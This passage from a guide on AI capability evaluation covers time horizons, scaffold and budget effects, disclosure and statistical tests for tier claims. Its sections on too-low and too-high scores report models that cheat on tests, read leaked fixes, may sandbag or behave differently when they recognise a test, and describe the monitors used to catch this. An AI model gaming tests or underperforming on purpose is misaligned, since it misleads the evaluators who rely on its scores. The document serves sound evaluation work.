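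Other differences could account for much of it. Suppose 15% of employees' requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to fulfil. To succeed at 80% of all requests, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others. For the model in the earlier example, this would shorten the 80% horizon from 97 minutes to about 20, a factor of five. If the companies count the time of staff who know the project, that could shorten it by another factor of 5 to 18. Together these would shorten the horizon by a factor of 25 to 90, so Naam's comparison could come out as it did even if METR's measurements are right.

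That would hardly reassure a buyer, whose requests are probably vague too and whose staff also know their projects. It also wouldn't explain Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than projections from METR's data implied, because constant factors would not change the growth rate. Four months is a short period, but METR's defenders most need to answer this part of the critique.

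### Whose time counts

The contractors METR timed had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR researcher David Rein explains in the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP) that METR chose skilled people because it wanted to time those who would normally do each task.

Leaving out failed attempts makes difficult tasks look too short. If one of four contractors finishes a task in five hours and the others give up after ten, METR counts it as a five-hour task. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises models' horizons by 28–47%, because the tasks they complete are harder than METR assumed. Rein agrees that failures contain useful information. METR could account for contractors who give up by using the methods medical statisticians use for patients who leave a trial early,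 but Rein thinks this would require more attempts per task.

METR's contractors knew less about each project than an employee would, which has the opposite effect. METR says its times therefore probably overstate how long an expert would take to do equivalent work in a regular job. The two errors may not cancel out, because the first depends on how many people fail and the second on how much the work relies on knowledge of the project.

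### Whether time is a proper scale of ability

Two tasks can take the same time and still differ greatly in difficulty. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, compared multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Both take a few minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise, because other tests already measure it and models did well on them while still failing at simple errands. Task length is supposed to reflect something closer to the number of actions required. A time horizon therefore can't replace a test of specialist knowledge, and a long horizon doesn't support a label such as "PhD-level".

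Even for the software tasks, multiplying human time by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and their fits predicted held-out results better. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but followed METR's formula closely outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

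This means that a doubled horizon is not a doubled ability, and Lewis made a similar point about benchmark scales in general. It does not undermine the exponential growth in horizons, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. Tiers within the flat stretch are nearly meaningless, because a model with a four-minute horizon may be almost as able as one with a 15-minute horizon. Current models are well past that range, but METR has timed so few people on tasks of a day or longer that another flat stretch there could go unnoticed.

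## Running the test so that the score reflects the model's ability

Changing the test conditions can change a model's pass rate or time horizon by more than the gap between two competing models, so an evaluator has to settle on one set of conditions before comparing scores.

### What moves a score

On a multiple-choice test, the evaluator chooses little more than the prompt and the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Epoch AI found that four common programs for running GPQA Diamond use differently worded prompts and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. When it ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The difference was not statistically significant on 198 questions, and scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same.

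An open-weight model's score can depend heavily on which company hosts it. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, which Epoch counted as wrong. Another ignored the effort setting, so gpt-oss did equally well at all three levels. An evaluator can catch such faults by first trying to reproduce a known score.

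The model version being tested can also be faulty. Eight days after first getting access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing. It then collected its main results again.

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, or harness, which controls what the model sees and when an attempt ends (*MedicalHarness*, 2026). Epoch found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

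The effect persists in newer models. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. These are the average scores, out of 100, for three of the models in three of the scaffolds:

| Scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 71.6 | 60.0 | 61.7 |
| OpenCode | 71.0 | 69.5 | 65.1 |
| Goose | 71.5 | 67.0 | 25.9 |

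Suppose a buyer accepts a score up to 5 points below GPT-5.6 Sol's. Kimi-K3 is within that margin in OpenCode and Goose but falls far short of it in Claude Code, where it scores below even the much smaller Qwen model.

For nine of the ten models, the best and worst scaffolds were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart. Some of that gap is chance, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once per task. If random variation gave each average a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst of seven equally good scaffolds would still differ by about 4 points. Small tests are noisier. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 of 15 customer-service tasks in one scaffold and 8 in another, but chance alone could move a result by about two tasks.

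Scaffolds also affect cost, though studies disagree on how much. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while their pass rates differed by at most 8 points. Yao and colleagues found a much smaller gap, averaging 331,000 tokens per task for OpenCode and 249,000 for Goose. The two studies used different tasks and models, and scaffolds may count tokens differently, so a buyer should measure the cost on its own work.

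The computer that runs the agent also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares one Claude model's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it made the test easier by letting the model use heavier methods, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 percentage points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

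The number of tries can change which model comes first. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) gave nine models eight tries at each of 160 private accounting tasks. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the grading criteria on average, Muse Spark 1.1 solved the most tasks at least once (21.5%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved the most tasks on all eight tries (2.6%). The last measure matters most to an accountant who can't check every result, and every model scored very low on it.

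Feedback between tries also affects the score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit answers repeatedly and gave credit if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 9 points when models got no feedback and 25 when they learned whether each answer was correct. Such feedback is realistic in hacking, but nobody has an answer key in contract review, so a test that gave feedback there would overstate what the model can do.

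### Equal conditions or each model's best

An evaluator can test all models under the same conditions or tune the set-up for each one. Using the same conditions avoids favouring a model because more effort went into its set-up, but the shared scaffold may suit one model badly. Tuning the set-up for each model avoids this problem but risks overfitting the set-up to the test. Epoch considers a standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models, but says that assessing frontier capability requires leading products such as Claude Code.

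The test conditions should follow from the tier claim. The legal department will run N and R in the same software, so it should test both in that software. A firm choosing between two finished products should test each as sold, with the same limits on time and money. A claim that a model falls below a safety threshold requires testing it under the conditions in which it performs best, because people who want to misuse it will look for them. A claim that one underlying model is generally better than another requires testing both under equal conditions in several scaffolds.

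Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, explain why the last kind of claim is so hard to support. They measure the reliability of a ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. For a ranking of models on one benchmark,

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *I*/*t* + *S*/*s* + *E*/(*ts*))

Here *M* is the variance from lasting differences between models. *I* is the variance from some models doing better on particular tasks, *S* is the variance from some models doing better with particular scaffolds, and *E* is the variance from everything else. The test uses *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the terms with *I* and *E* but leaves *S*/*s* unchanged. If *S* is as large as *M*, the reliability of a test with one scaffold cannot exceed 0.5, while using three scaffolds raises the limit to 0.75.

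On existing benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Adding similar tasks, even infinitely many, would raise the reliabilities for models by at most about 0.10. An agent leaderboard can therefore be poor evidence about which company has the better model, even when it is good evidence about which product to buy.

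An equal budget can be set in money or in tokens. For example, each model might get $5 per task and use 90% of its tokens as input, the split that Benchek and colleagues assume. At list prices, without discounts for repeated input, $5 buys about 890,000 tokens from Claude Opus 5.5 but only 450,000 from Fable 5.2. A buyer should usually give each model the same amount of money. A researcher comparing how well models use a given amount of text might give each the same number of tokens, though companies' tokenizers split text differently.

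### Score against cost

A single score doesn't show how performance changes with the budget. The table continues the contract-review example with invented scores and assumes the test is large enough that chance differences are negligible. At the department's original limit of $2, the scores match the earlier result.

| Limit per contract | N passes | R passes | N minus R |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 74% | 62% | +12 points |
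| $1 | 80% | 76% | +4 points |
| $2 | 83.5% | 85% | −1.5 points |
| $5 | 84% | 91% | −7 points |

With a margin of 5 points, N reaches R's level at each of the first three limits but not at $5. N's curve is nearly flat by then, while R's is still rising. If the tier were instead a fixed pass rate of 80%, N would reach it at $1 and R only at $2. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found such crossings among real models when it compared rankings at different token budgets.

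Time horizons also depend on the token budget. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the 80% horizon on hacking tasks for the best models tested rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. These models would therefore miss a "day-long" tier of eight hours at the smaller budget but reach it at the larger one. If the horizon followed a power law between the two budgets, it would pass eight hours at about 21 million tokens.

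Newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones do, so a low limit can also hide progress. Among models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Raising the token limit doesn't improve scores equally on every test. When McFadyen and colleagues raised it from 64,000 tokens to 5 million, the score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 12 points. An even larger increase in the limit added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test. Three models in the accounting test did slightly better with a limit of 5 million tokens than with none. Benchek and colleagues think a visible limit made the models commit to an answer.

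Drawing the curve requires running the same tasks at every budget. If evaluators instead sort the runs from a single test by how much of the budget each used, higher use can appear to lower scores, because models use more on hard tasks. In the accounting test, scores rose with the budget, but at any given budget, models scored lower on the tasks where they used more of it.

### When the score is too low

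The clearest sign of weak elicitation is a score that is still rising at the token limit. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, which suggested that a larger budget would not have changed the result much. METR also tried other scaffolds, because a developer's own product is not always the best set-up for its model. The model's estimated time horizon was under an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's, although the task sets differed slightly.

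Refusals also lower a score. A model that declines a biology question may be able to answer it, and a user who gets around the safeguards could obtain the answer. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it also had access to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safety restrictions.

A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters most for safety thresholds, where a low score can keep a model on sale. One check is to read the reasoning the model writes while it works. METR examined 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using a second model to monitor most of them. The monitor flagged seven for possible sandbagging, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms.

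That monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. If three transcripts had contained similar reasoning, it would have missed all three only about 1% of the time. METR still called its evidence weak, because real sandbagging could be subtler than the artificial examples and because a model could hold back without writing down why.

Extra training can help show whether a test understated a model's ability, without relying on what the model writes. The evaluator trains a copy of the model on correct solutions to some of the tasks and tests it on others. Suppose its score rises from 30% to 70% after 50 examples, while a reference model with the same starting score rises only to 35%. Fifty examples are unlikely to have taught the first model so much, so it probably had most of the ability already and the original test failed to bring it out. If both models' scores rise to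 70%, the examples may just have taught the expected format.

A small gain is harder to interpret, because the training may have been poor. Longer training can teach the model a new ability. The result then no longer describes the original model, though it may show what a determined attacker could turn it into. Outsiders need either the model's weights or permission to train it.

### When the score is too high

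Some agents get high scores by exploiting the test. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench because a misconfigured environment let it read the projects' later fixes. According to CSIS, models in an internal OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 obtained information that helped them cheat.

How an evaluator treats cheating can decide the verdict. METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold, and calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

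| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheats as failures, which may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving cheats out removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. For an eight-hour tier, the verdict is undecided if cheats count as failures, but the model reaches the tier if they are left out. METR considered none of the three treatments a robust measurement. It is better to close the loopholes and run those tasks again, if time allows.

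Evaluators have to find cheating before they can decide how to count it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 runs. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of those as cheating. Those 14 were only 4% of the runs, but marking them as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. The monitor had caught 95% of known cases from other models. At that rate it would have missed about one case here, but it could have missed more if this model cheated in less familiar ways.

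A model can also recognise that it is being tested. It may then raise its score by working more carefully than it would for an ordinary user, or by aiming for what it expects the grader to reward. On a test of dangerous skills, it could hold back instead. METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to recognise its tasks as tests fairly easily. The legal department can reduce the problem by mixing test contracts into the normal queue, with the usual instructions and file names. If the model does much better on contracts labelled as a test, its score on the unlabelled ones is more useful.

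### Asking the developer

Only the developer knows some of the facts that affect a score. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about how the company had trained the model and what it knew about the model's abilities. The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). Automated review of GPT-5's reasoning also suggested that the model was not underperforming on purpose, and uncovered many cases of cheating.

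METR published a summary of the answers it received for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later that year. OpenAI stated that:

- it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities in the model;
- training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- METR's results fitted the trend expected from the growth in training compute;
- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results;
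- it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

Each answer covers something that testing alone can't easily establish. For example, a transcript that shows no bad intentions is much better evidence if training never penalised the model for writing them down. But METR did not verify the statements, and a developer can only report what it has noticed. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. Assurances are most useful when they are specific enough that a later audit or a former employee could contradict them.

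### What to disclose

When testers leave out details of how they ran a test, a disagreement between their scores can be impossible to resolve. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch suspected that the two tests used different settings, and it notes that testers often don't publish their settings. Epoch publishes the code for its own tests and, for most benchmarks, a log of every exchange with the model. Developers can also use a reporting checklist called STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined recent model releases for that checklist.

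For others to judge a score behind a tier claim, the evaluator should disclose:

- **Model:** the exact version, effort setting and host, and whether safety filters were active.
- **Tasks:** the version of the test, how many tasks the model attempted, and the reason for leaving any out. OpenAI, for instance, ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 model.
- **Instructions and sampling:** the full prompts, the temperature and any other settings. For a private test, a sample prompt can show the format.
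- **Scaffold and computer:** the scaffold's name and version, the tools, any web access, and the limits on memory, processing power and time.
- **Budget:** the limit in tokens and money, the amount the model actually used, and scores at several budgets if the curve was still rising.
- **Tries and feedback:** the number of tries, what the model learned between them, and whether the score uses the first, last, best or average result.
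- **Grading and uncertainty:** who or what graded the work, how often graders agreed, the number of repeated runs and the confidence interval.
- **Failures of the test:** the number of refusals, technical errors and cheating attempts, how each counted, and the score under other reasonable rules.
- **Elicitation:** the other prompts, scaffolds and training that the evaluator tried, and whether each model received the same effort.
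- **Transcript review:** how many runs people or monitors read, what they looked for, and how often the monitor catches known cases.
- **Independence:** who paid, how long the evaluator had access, which developer assurances it relied on without checking, and who could edit or block the report.

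## Deciding from the scores whether the tier is reached

Even a well-run test covers only some of the tasks that matter, and a different sample of tasks would give different scores. Before deciding whether a model reaches the tier, an evaluator has to estimate how much of the gap between two models' scores could be due to chance.

Suppose a software company fixes bugs with a reference model, R, and a vendor says that a cheaper model, N, is as good. The company runs both on 200 private tasks from its own records. R solves 124 (62%) and N solves 116 (58%). The company had decided in advance to accept a shortfall of up to 5 percentage points. N's shortfall of 4 points is within that limit, but this isn't enough to show that N has reached R's level.

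### Standard errors and confidence intervals

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks,

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This gives a standard error of 3.5 points for N and 3.4 for R. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so N's runs from 51.2% to 64.8% and R's from 55.3% to 68.7%. If the company repeated the test many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score.

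These formulas are much older than language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to apply them to benchmarks by treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical set. The interval therefore covers only random variation in which questions were drawn. Even a narrow interval doesn't account for contamination, a faulty grader or a biased choice of tasks.

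To compare the models, the company needs an interval for the difference between their scores, because the overlap between the two separate intervals doesn't settle the question. If it knew only the two scores, it would combine their standard errors as √(3.4² + 3.5²) = 4.9 points, and the interval for N minus R would run from −13.6 to +5.6.

### Comparing the models task by task

Both models attempted the same tasks, so the company also knows where they disagreed:

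| | N solves the task | N fails |
|---|---|---|
| **R solves the task** | 102 | 22 |
| **R fails** | 14 | 62 |

The 164 tasks on which the models agree add nothing to the gap. In a paired comparison, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the other 36. If R alone solves *b* tasks and N alone solves *c*,

standard error of the difference = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

With *b* = 22 and *c* = 14, the standard error is 3.0 points, and the interval shrinks to −9.9 to +1.9. Without pairing, the company would have needed about 540 tasks for an interval this narrow. Pairing only requires keeping the result for each task, and both Miller and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommend it as a general practice.

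Pairing helps because the two models tend to do badly on the same tasks. Tasks can resemble one another, and an evaluator who ignores this will get an interval that is too narrow. One mistaken assumption about a software project may cause a model to fail to fix any of its bugs, so four bugs from one project provide less information than four from different projects. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times as large as the simple one. On MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in several languages, it was nearly twice as large.

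For groups of equal size, the correction multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of tasks in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the company's tasks came from 50 projects with four bugs each, and N's leads or deficits on tasks from the same project had a correlation of 0.3. The interval would widen to between −12.1 and +4.1, as if there were only 105 independent tasks. The calculations below assume that all 200 tasks are independent.

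### Better, not much worse, or above a bar

The same results can support one claim about N and leave another open:

| Claim | What the evaluator must show | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| N is better than R | N minus R is above 0 | −9.9 to +1.9 | Undecided |
| N is at most 5 points worse than R | N minus R is above −5 | −9.9 to +1.9 | Undecided |
| N solves at least half of such tasks | N's own score is above 50% | 51.2% to 64.8% | Reached |

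Statisticians call these tests superiority, non-inferiority and comparison with a fixed standard. The non-inferiority test is the right one for the vendor's claim that N is "as good as R". Drug regulators use it when a new medicine is cheaper or safer than the old one but may be slightly less effective. A buyer has no reason to ask for the related equivalence test, which also requires that N not be *better* than R by more than the margin.

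A fixed bar doesn't need a reference model, but the result depends heavily on where the bar is set. N clears a bar of 50% and fails one of 65%, but the result at 55% is undecided.

The non-inferiority margin must be based on how the model will be used. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a margin tied to something concrete, such as a service agreement or an energy budget, over a round number. The software company can calculate its margin from what it saves and what failures cost. If N saves $2 per task and each additional failure costs $40 of an engineer's time, 5 more failures in every 100 tasks cancel the savings. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points and advises a smaller one where a wrong action costs much more than a human review.

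### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

The interval includes a shortfall of almost 10 points, twice what the company can accept. A vendor could still truthfully describe these results as "no significant difference between N and R". By McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, two equally good models would split 36 disagreements at least as unevenly as 22 to 14 about 24% of the time, well above the conventional 5% limit.

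The fewer tasks a test has, the easier it is to support a claim of "no significant difference", which gives a vendor who wants to make that claim a reason to test less. On a test with 20 tasks, R could solve five that N fails, and N one that R fails. R would then lead by 20 percentage points (25% minus 5%), but the difference would still not be significant.

Published comparisons often stop after finding no significant difference. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered 20.1% of 268 research questions correctly and Gemini Flash answered 18.4%, a difference that was not significant. This doesn't show that Gemini Flash has reached the level of Opus 4.6, because the paper's significance test was not designed to establish similarity and included no margin for how far apart the scores could be and still count as similar.

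*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) shows how to test similarity properly. It fixed a margin of 5 points in advance and compared models on 635 paired items. One set-up with GPT-5.3-chat was equivalent to GPT-5.2. Against Opus 4.6, equivalence held only with a margin of 7 points, so the paper claims only near-parity there. Each model had only one run, so the intervals exclude variation between runs.

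The opposite mistake is to treat any statistically significant difference as important. With enough tasks, almost any two models will differ significantly. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, with 900 pairs per model. For four models, the difference between languages was significant but at most 4.8 points, well within the 10-point margin.

An evaluator who doesn't know the reader's margin can report the smallest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for its own results. For N, that margin is just under 10 points, so a buyer with a margin of 12 points could accept N without a new test.

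### How many tasks the company needs

The company could have predicted that 200 tasks would probably be too few. Suppose N and R were truly equal and disagreed on 18% of tasks, as they did here. A test of 200 tasks would then have had only a 38% chance of showing that N was within the margin. This chance of reaching the right "yes" is the test's power, and evaluators usually aim for 80%. For a non-inferiority test,

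*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *v* / (margin − true shortfall)²

Here *v* is the variance of the difference on a single task, which roughly equals the share of tasks on which the models disagree, 0.18. For 80% power, *z*₂ is 0.84. The value of *z*₁ depends on how often the company is willing to pass a model that is exactly 5 points worse. Many equivalence tests set this rate at 5%, which corresponds to a 90% interval and a *z*₁ of 1.645. The company would then need about 445 tasks. The stricter rule in the table above uses a 95% interval, which lowers the rate to 2.5% and requires about 565 tasks.

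Both figures assume that N is as good as R. If N were truly 2 points worse, it should still pass, but it would be only 3 points above the lowest acceptable score instead of 5, and the test would need more than 1,200 tasks instead of 445. In the earlier example, 400 contracts were enough for the legal department because its two models disagreed on fewer than 10% of them.

When new tasks are scarce, the company can run each model several times on the existing tasks and average the results. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, the size of GPQA Diamond, going from one try per question to ten cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. More tries reduce the variance from individual runs, but not the variance from which tasks are in the test. If each source accounted for half of the variance in the company's test, four tries per task would narrow the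 interval from ±5.9 points to ±4.6, while four times as many tasks would narrow it to ±2.9.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make runs more consistent, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. For example, a model that solves one task 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may, at a lower temperature, always solve the first and always fail the second.

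### Small tests and imperfect graders

The simple formulas assume a large number of tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of different sizes and found that the usual intervals were too narrow. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formulas also fail at extreme scores. If a model solves all 20 tasks in a test, the standard error comes out as zero, which would mean that the model can never fail. For the same result, the Wilson interval, an older method that they recommend, runs from 84% to 100%.

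Arawjo (2026) simulated tests with 15 to 100 items in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. The paper also recommends the Wilson interval for a single score. For paired pass-or-fail results, a simple adjustment by Bonett and Price did better in the worst cases than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method. Arawjo also warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that draws new samples from the existing results, because its intervals were nearly always too narrow in small tests. With the company's 200 tasks, the choice of method hardly matters. The Bonett–Price interval is −9.9 to +2.0.

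Using a model as a grader adds uncertainty to the score. In the earlier contract review example, an AI grader passed 88% of 400 reviews, but two lawyers who regraded 100 of them were stricter by 9 points, which lowered the corrected score to 79%. Suppose that, of those 100, the grader had passed 11 reviews that the lawyers failed and failed 2 that they passed. The interval around the corrected score would be about ±7 points, compared with ±3 for the raw score. The correction is needed even when the grader and people agree closely. For ratings on a five-point scale, Arawjo found that the risk of a false finding was highest when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect agreement.

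### Bayesian verdicts

The company most wants to know the probability that N is within the margin. Unlike a confidence interval, a Bayesian analysis gives this probability, but it needs a starting assumption about which gaps between N and R are plausible. If the company considers all gaps equally likely beforehand, the test results give about a 63% probability that N is at most 5 points worse than R, and a 9% probability that N is better. Epoch AI's probabilities that one model is more capable than another are of the same kind.

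The method can also estimate which of several tiers a model belongs to. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) used six known models to divide the ranking into seven intervals, then calculated the probability that a new model belonged in each. An evaluator could report a 70% chance that a model ranks between two of the known models. The uncertainty grew sharply when the test had ten questions or fewer.

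More elaborate statistical models estimate the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of each AI model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, uses them to separate the sources of variation in a score. Such a model can lose precision if it omits a source of variation. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compared six language models on 1,497 questions. A statistical model that included only the subject of each question was less precise than a simple paired test, and it matched the test's precision only after the analysts added a term for each question.

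### When the model never succeeds

Long tests of dangerous skills may allow only ten tries, and a model that fails all of them may still be able to do the task. A model with a true success rate *q* fails all of *n* independent tries with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. Ten failures in ten tries would therefore happen at least 5% of the time for any true success rate up to 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

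| Tries without a success | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten tries at one task also reveal little about other tasks of the same kind. An evaluator limited to ten runs has to choose between measuring one task fairly well and sampling ten tasks once each.

Ending a test early is risky when successes are rare, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail ten tries in a row about 90% of the time. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once the Bayesian interval is narrow enough. In nine trials, the tool cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% and gave nearly the same scores. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it treats the interval as five times as wide as it is, so it keeps testing for longer. The nine trials did not test this safeguard,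 because even the weakest model in them succeeded about 5% of the time.

### When the model succeeds only sometimes

Suppose a model solves a task 80% of the time and its tries are independent. In five tries, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 33% chance of succeeding every time. Someone who can recognise a good answer and discard the rest will therefore find the model nearly perfect, while someone who runs it unattended once every weekday will see at least one failure in about two weeks out of three.

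A model can also average 80% by always solving four-fifths of the tasks and never solving the others, in which case it gets five out of five on 80% of the tasks. Only repeated tries can distinguish these cases, and a few tries leave a lot of doubt. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes estimating each question's success rate with a Bayesian formula that also gives the uncertainty. With no prior information, four successes in five tries give an estimate of 71%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 96%.

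*Humanity's First Exam*, the test of easy questions that Google researchers published in November 2026, makes consistency the main result. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions. These are the results for the five best models:

| What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one success per family | 100% |
| A right answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right answers throughout a family, on repeated tries | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

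For the weakest of the 18 models, the most lenient and strictest measures differed by 80 points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. A company whose tasks contain no images might therefore see more consistent results than these.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries. The exam therefore consists of easy questions known to cause trouble, and the 86% doesn't estimate how reliable these models are on ordinary easy questions. The results are more useful for showing that a high single-try score can hide inconsistency, and for comparing models. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 432 of the prompts are private and that the confidence intervals treat each family as a unit. This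 grouping matters because 136 families carry less information than 544 unrelated questions would.

Small error rates also add up over the parts of a long job, so a tier for unattended work should state how consistently the model must succeed. The software company could count a task as solved only if the model fixes the bug in all five tries, then apply the same paired comparison and margin to those results.

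### Testing again until the answer is yes

After an "undecided" result, the company can add more tasks. But if it checks the interval after each batch and stops as soon as N passes, N has several chances to pass by luck. If N is truly 5 points worse than R, exactly the allowed margin, a single test with a 95% interval would wrongly pass it 2.5% of the time. Five checks, one after each of five equal-sized batches, would raise that to about 7%.

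The company can avoid this by planning the checks. Two checks, one after 200 tasks and one after 400, keep the error rate close to 2.5% if each uses a 97% interval instead of a 95% one. Pilditch's rule also reduces the problem, because it ends testing when the estimate is precise, whether or not the result is favourable.

Testing many models creates the same problem. If 20 cheap models were all exactly 5 points worse than R and their errors were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed. In the comparison of six models on 1,497 questions, which involved 15 pairs, two differences that looked significant in separate tests were no longer significant after the analysts corrected for the number of comparisons. To hold the overall error rate at 2.5% for 20 candidates, the company would have to use intervals of about 99.75%, which would require many more tasks.

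Choosing the best of several runs or set-ups also inflates the result, as it can on Arena. If the vendor picked the best of ten equally good prompts, and luck moved each score by about 2 points, N's deficit would shrink from 4 points to about 1. Choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and measuring its score on another avoids this problem. A vendor who reports only the best run should at least state how many runs they did.

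### Letting the costs set the rule

The 95% interval is a convention, and it implies a view about costs. With no prior information, it passes N only when there is at least a 97.5% probability that N is within the margin. That is the right standard if a false "yes" costs 39 times as much as a false "no". In general, an evaluator should say "yes" when

probability that the tier is reached > cost of a false "yes" / (cost of a false "yes" + cost of a false "no")

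The company estimated a 63% probability that N reaches the tier. If a false "yes" and a false "no" were equally bad, the threshold would be 50% and N would pass. If a false "yes" were three times as bad, the threshold would be 75% and N would fail.

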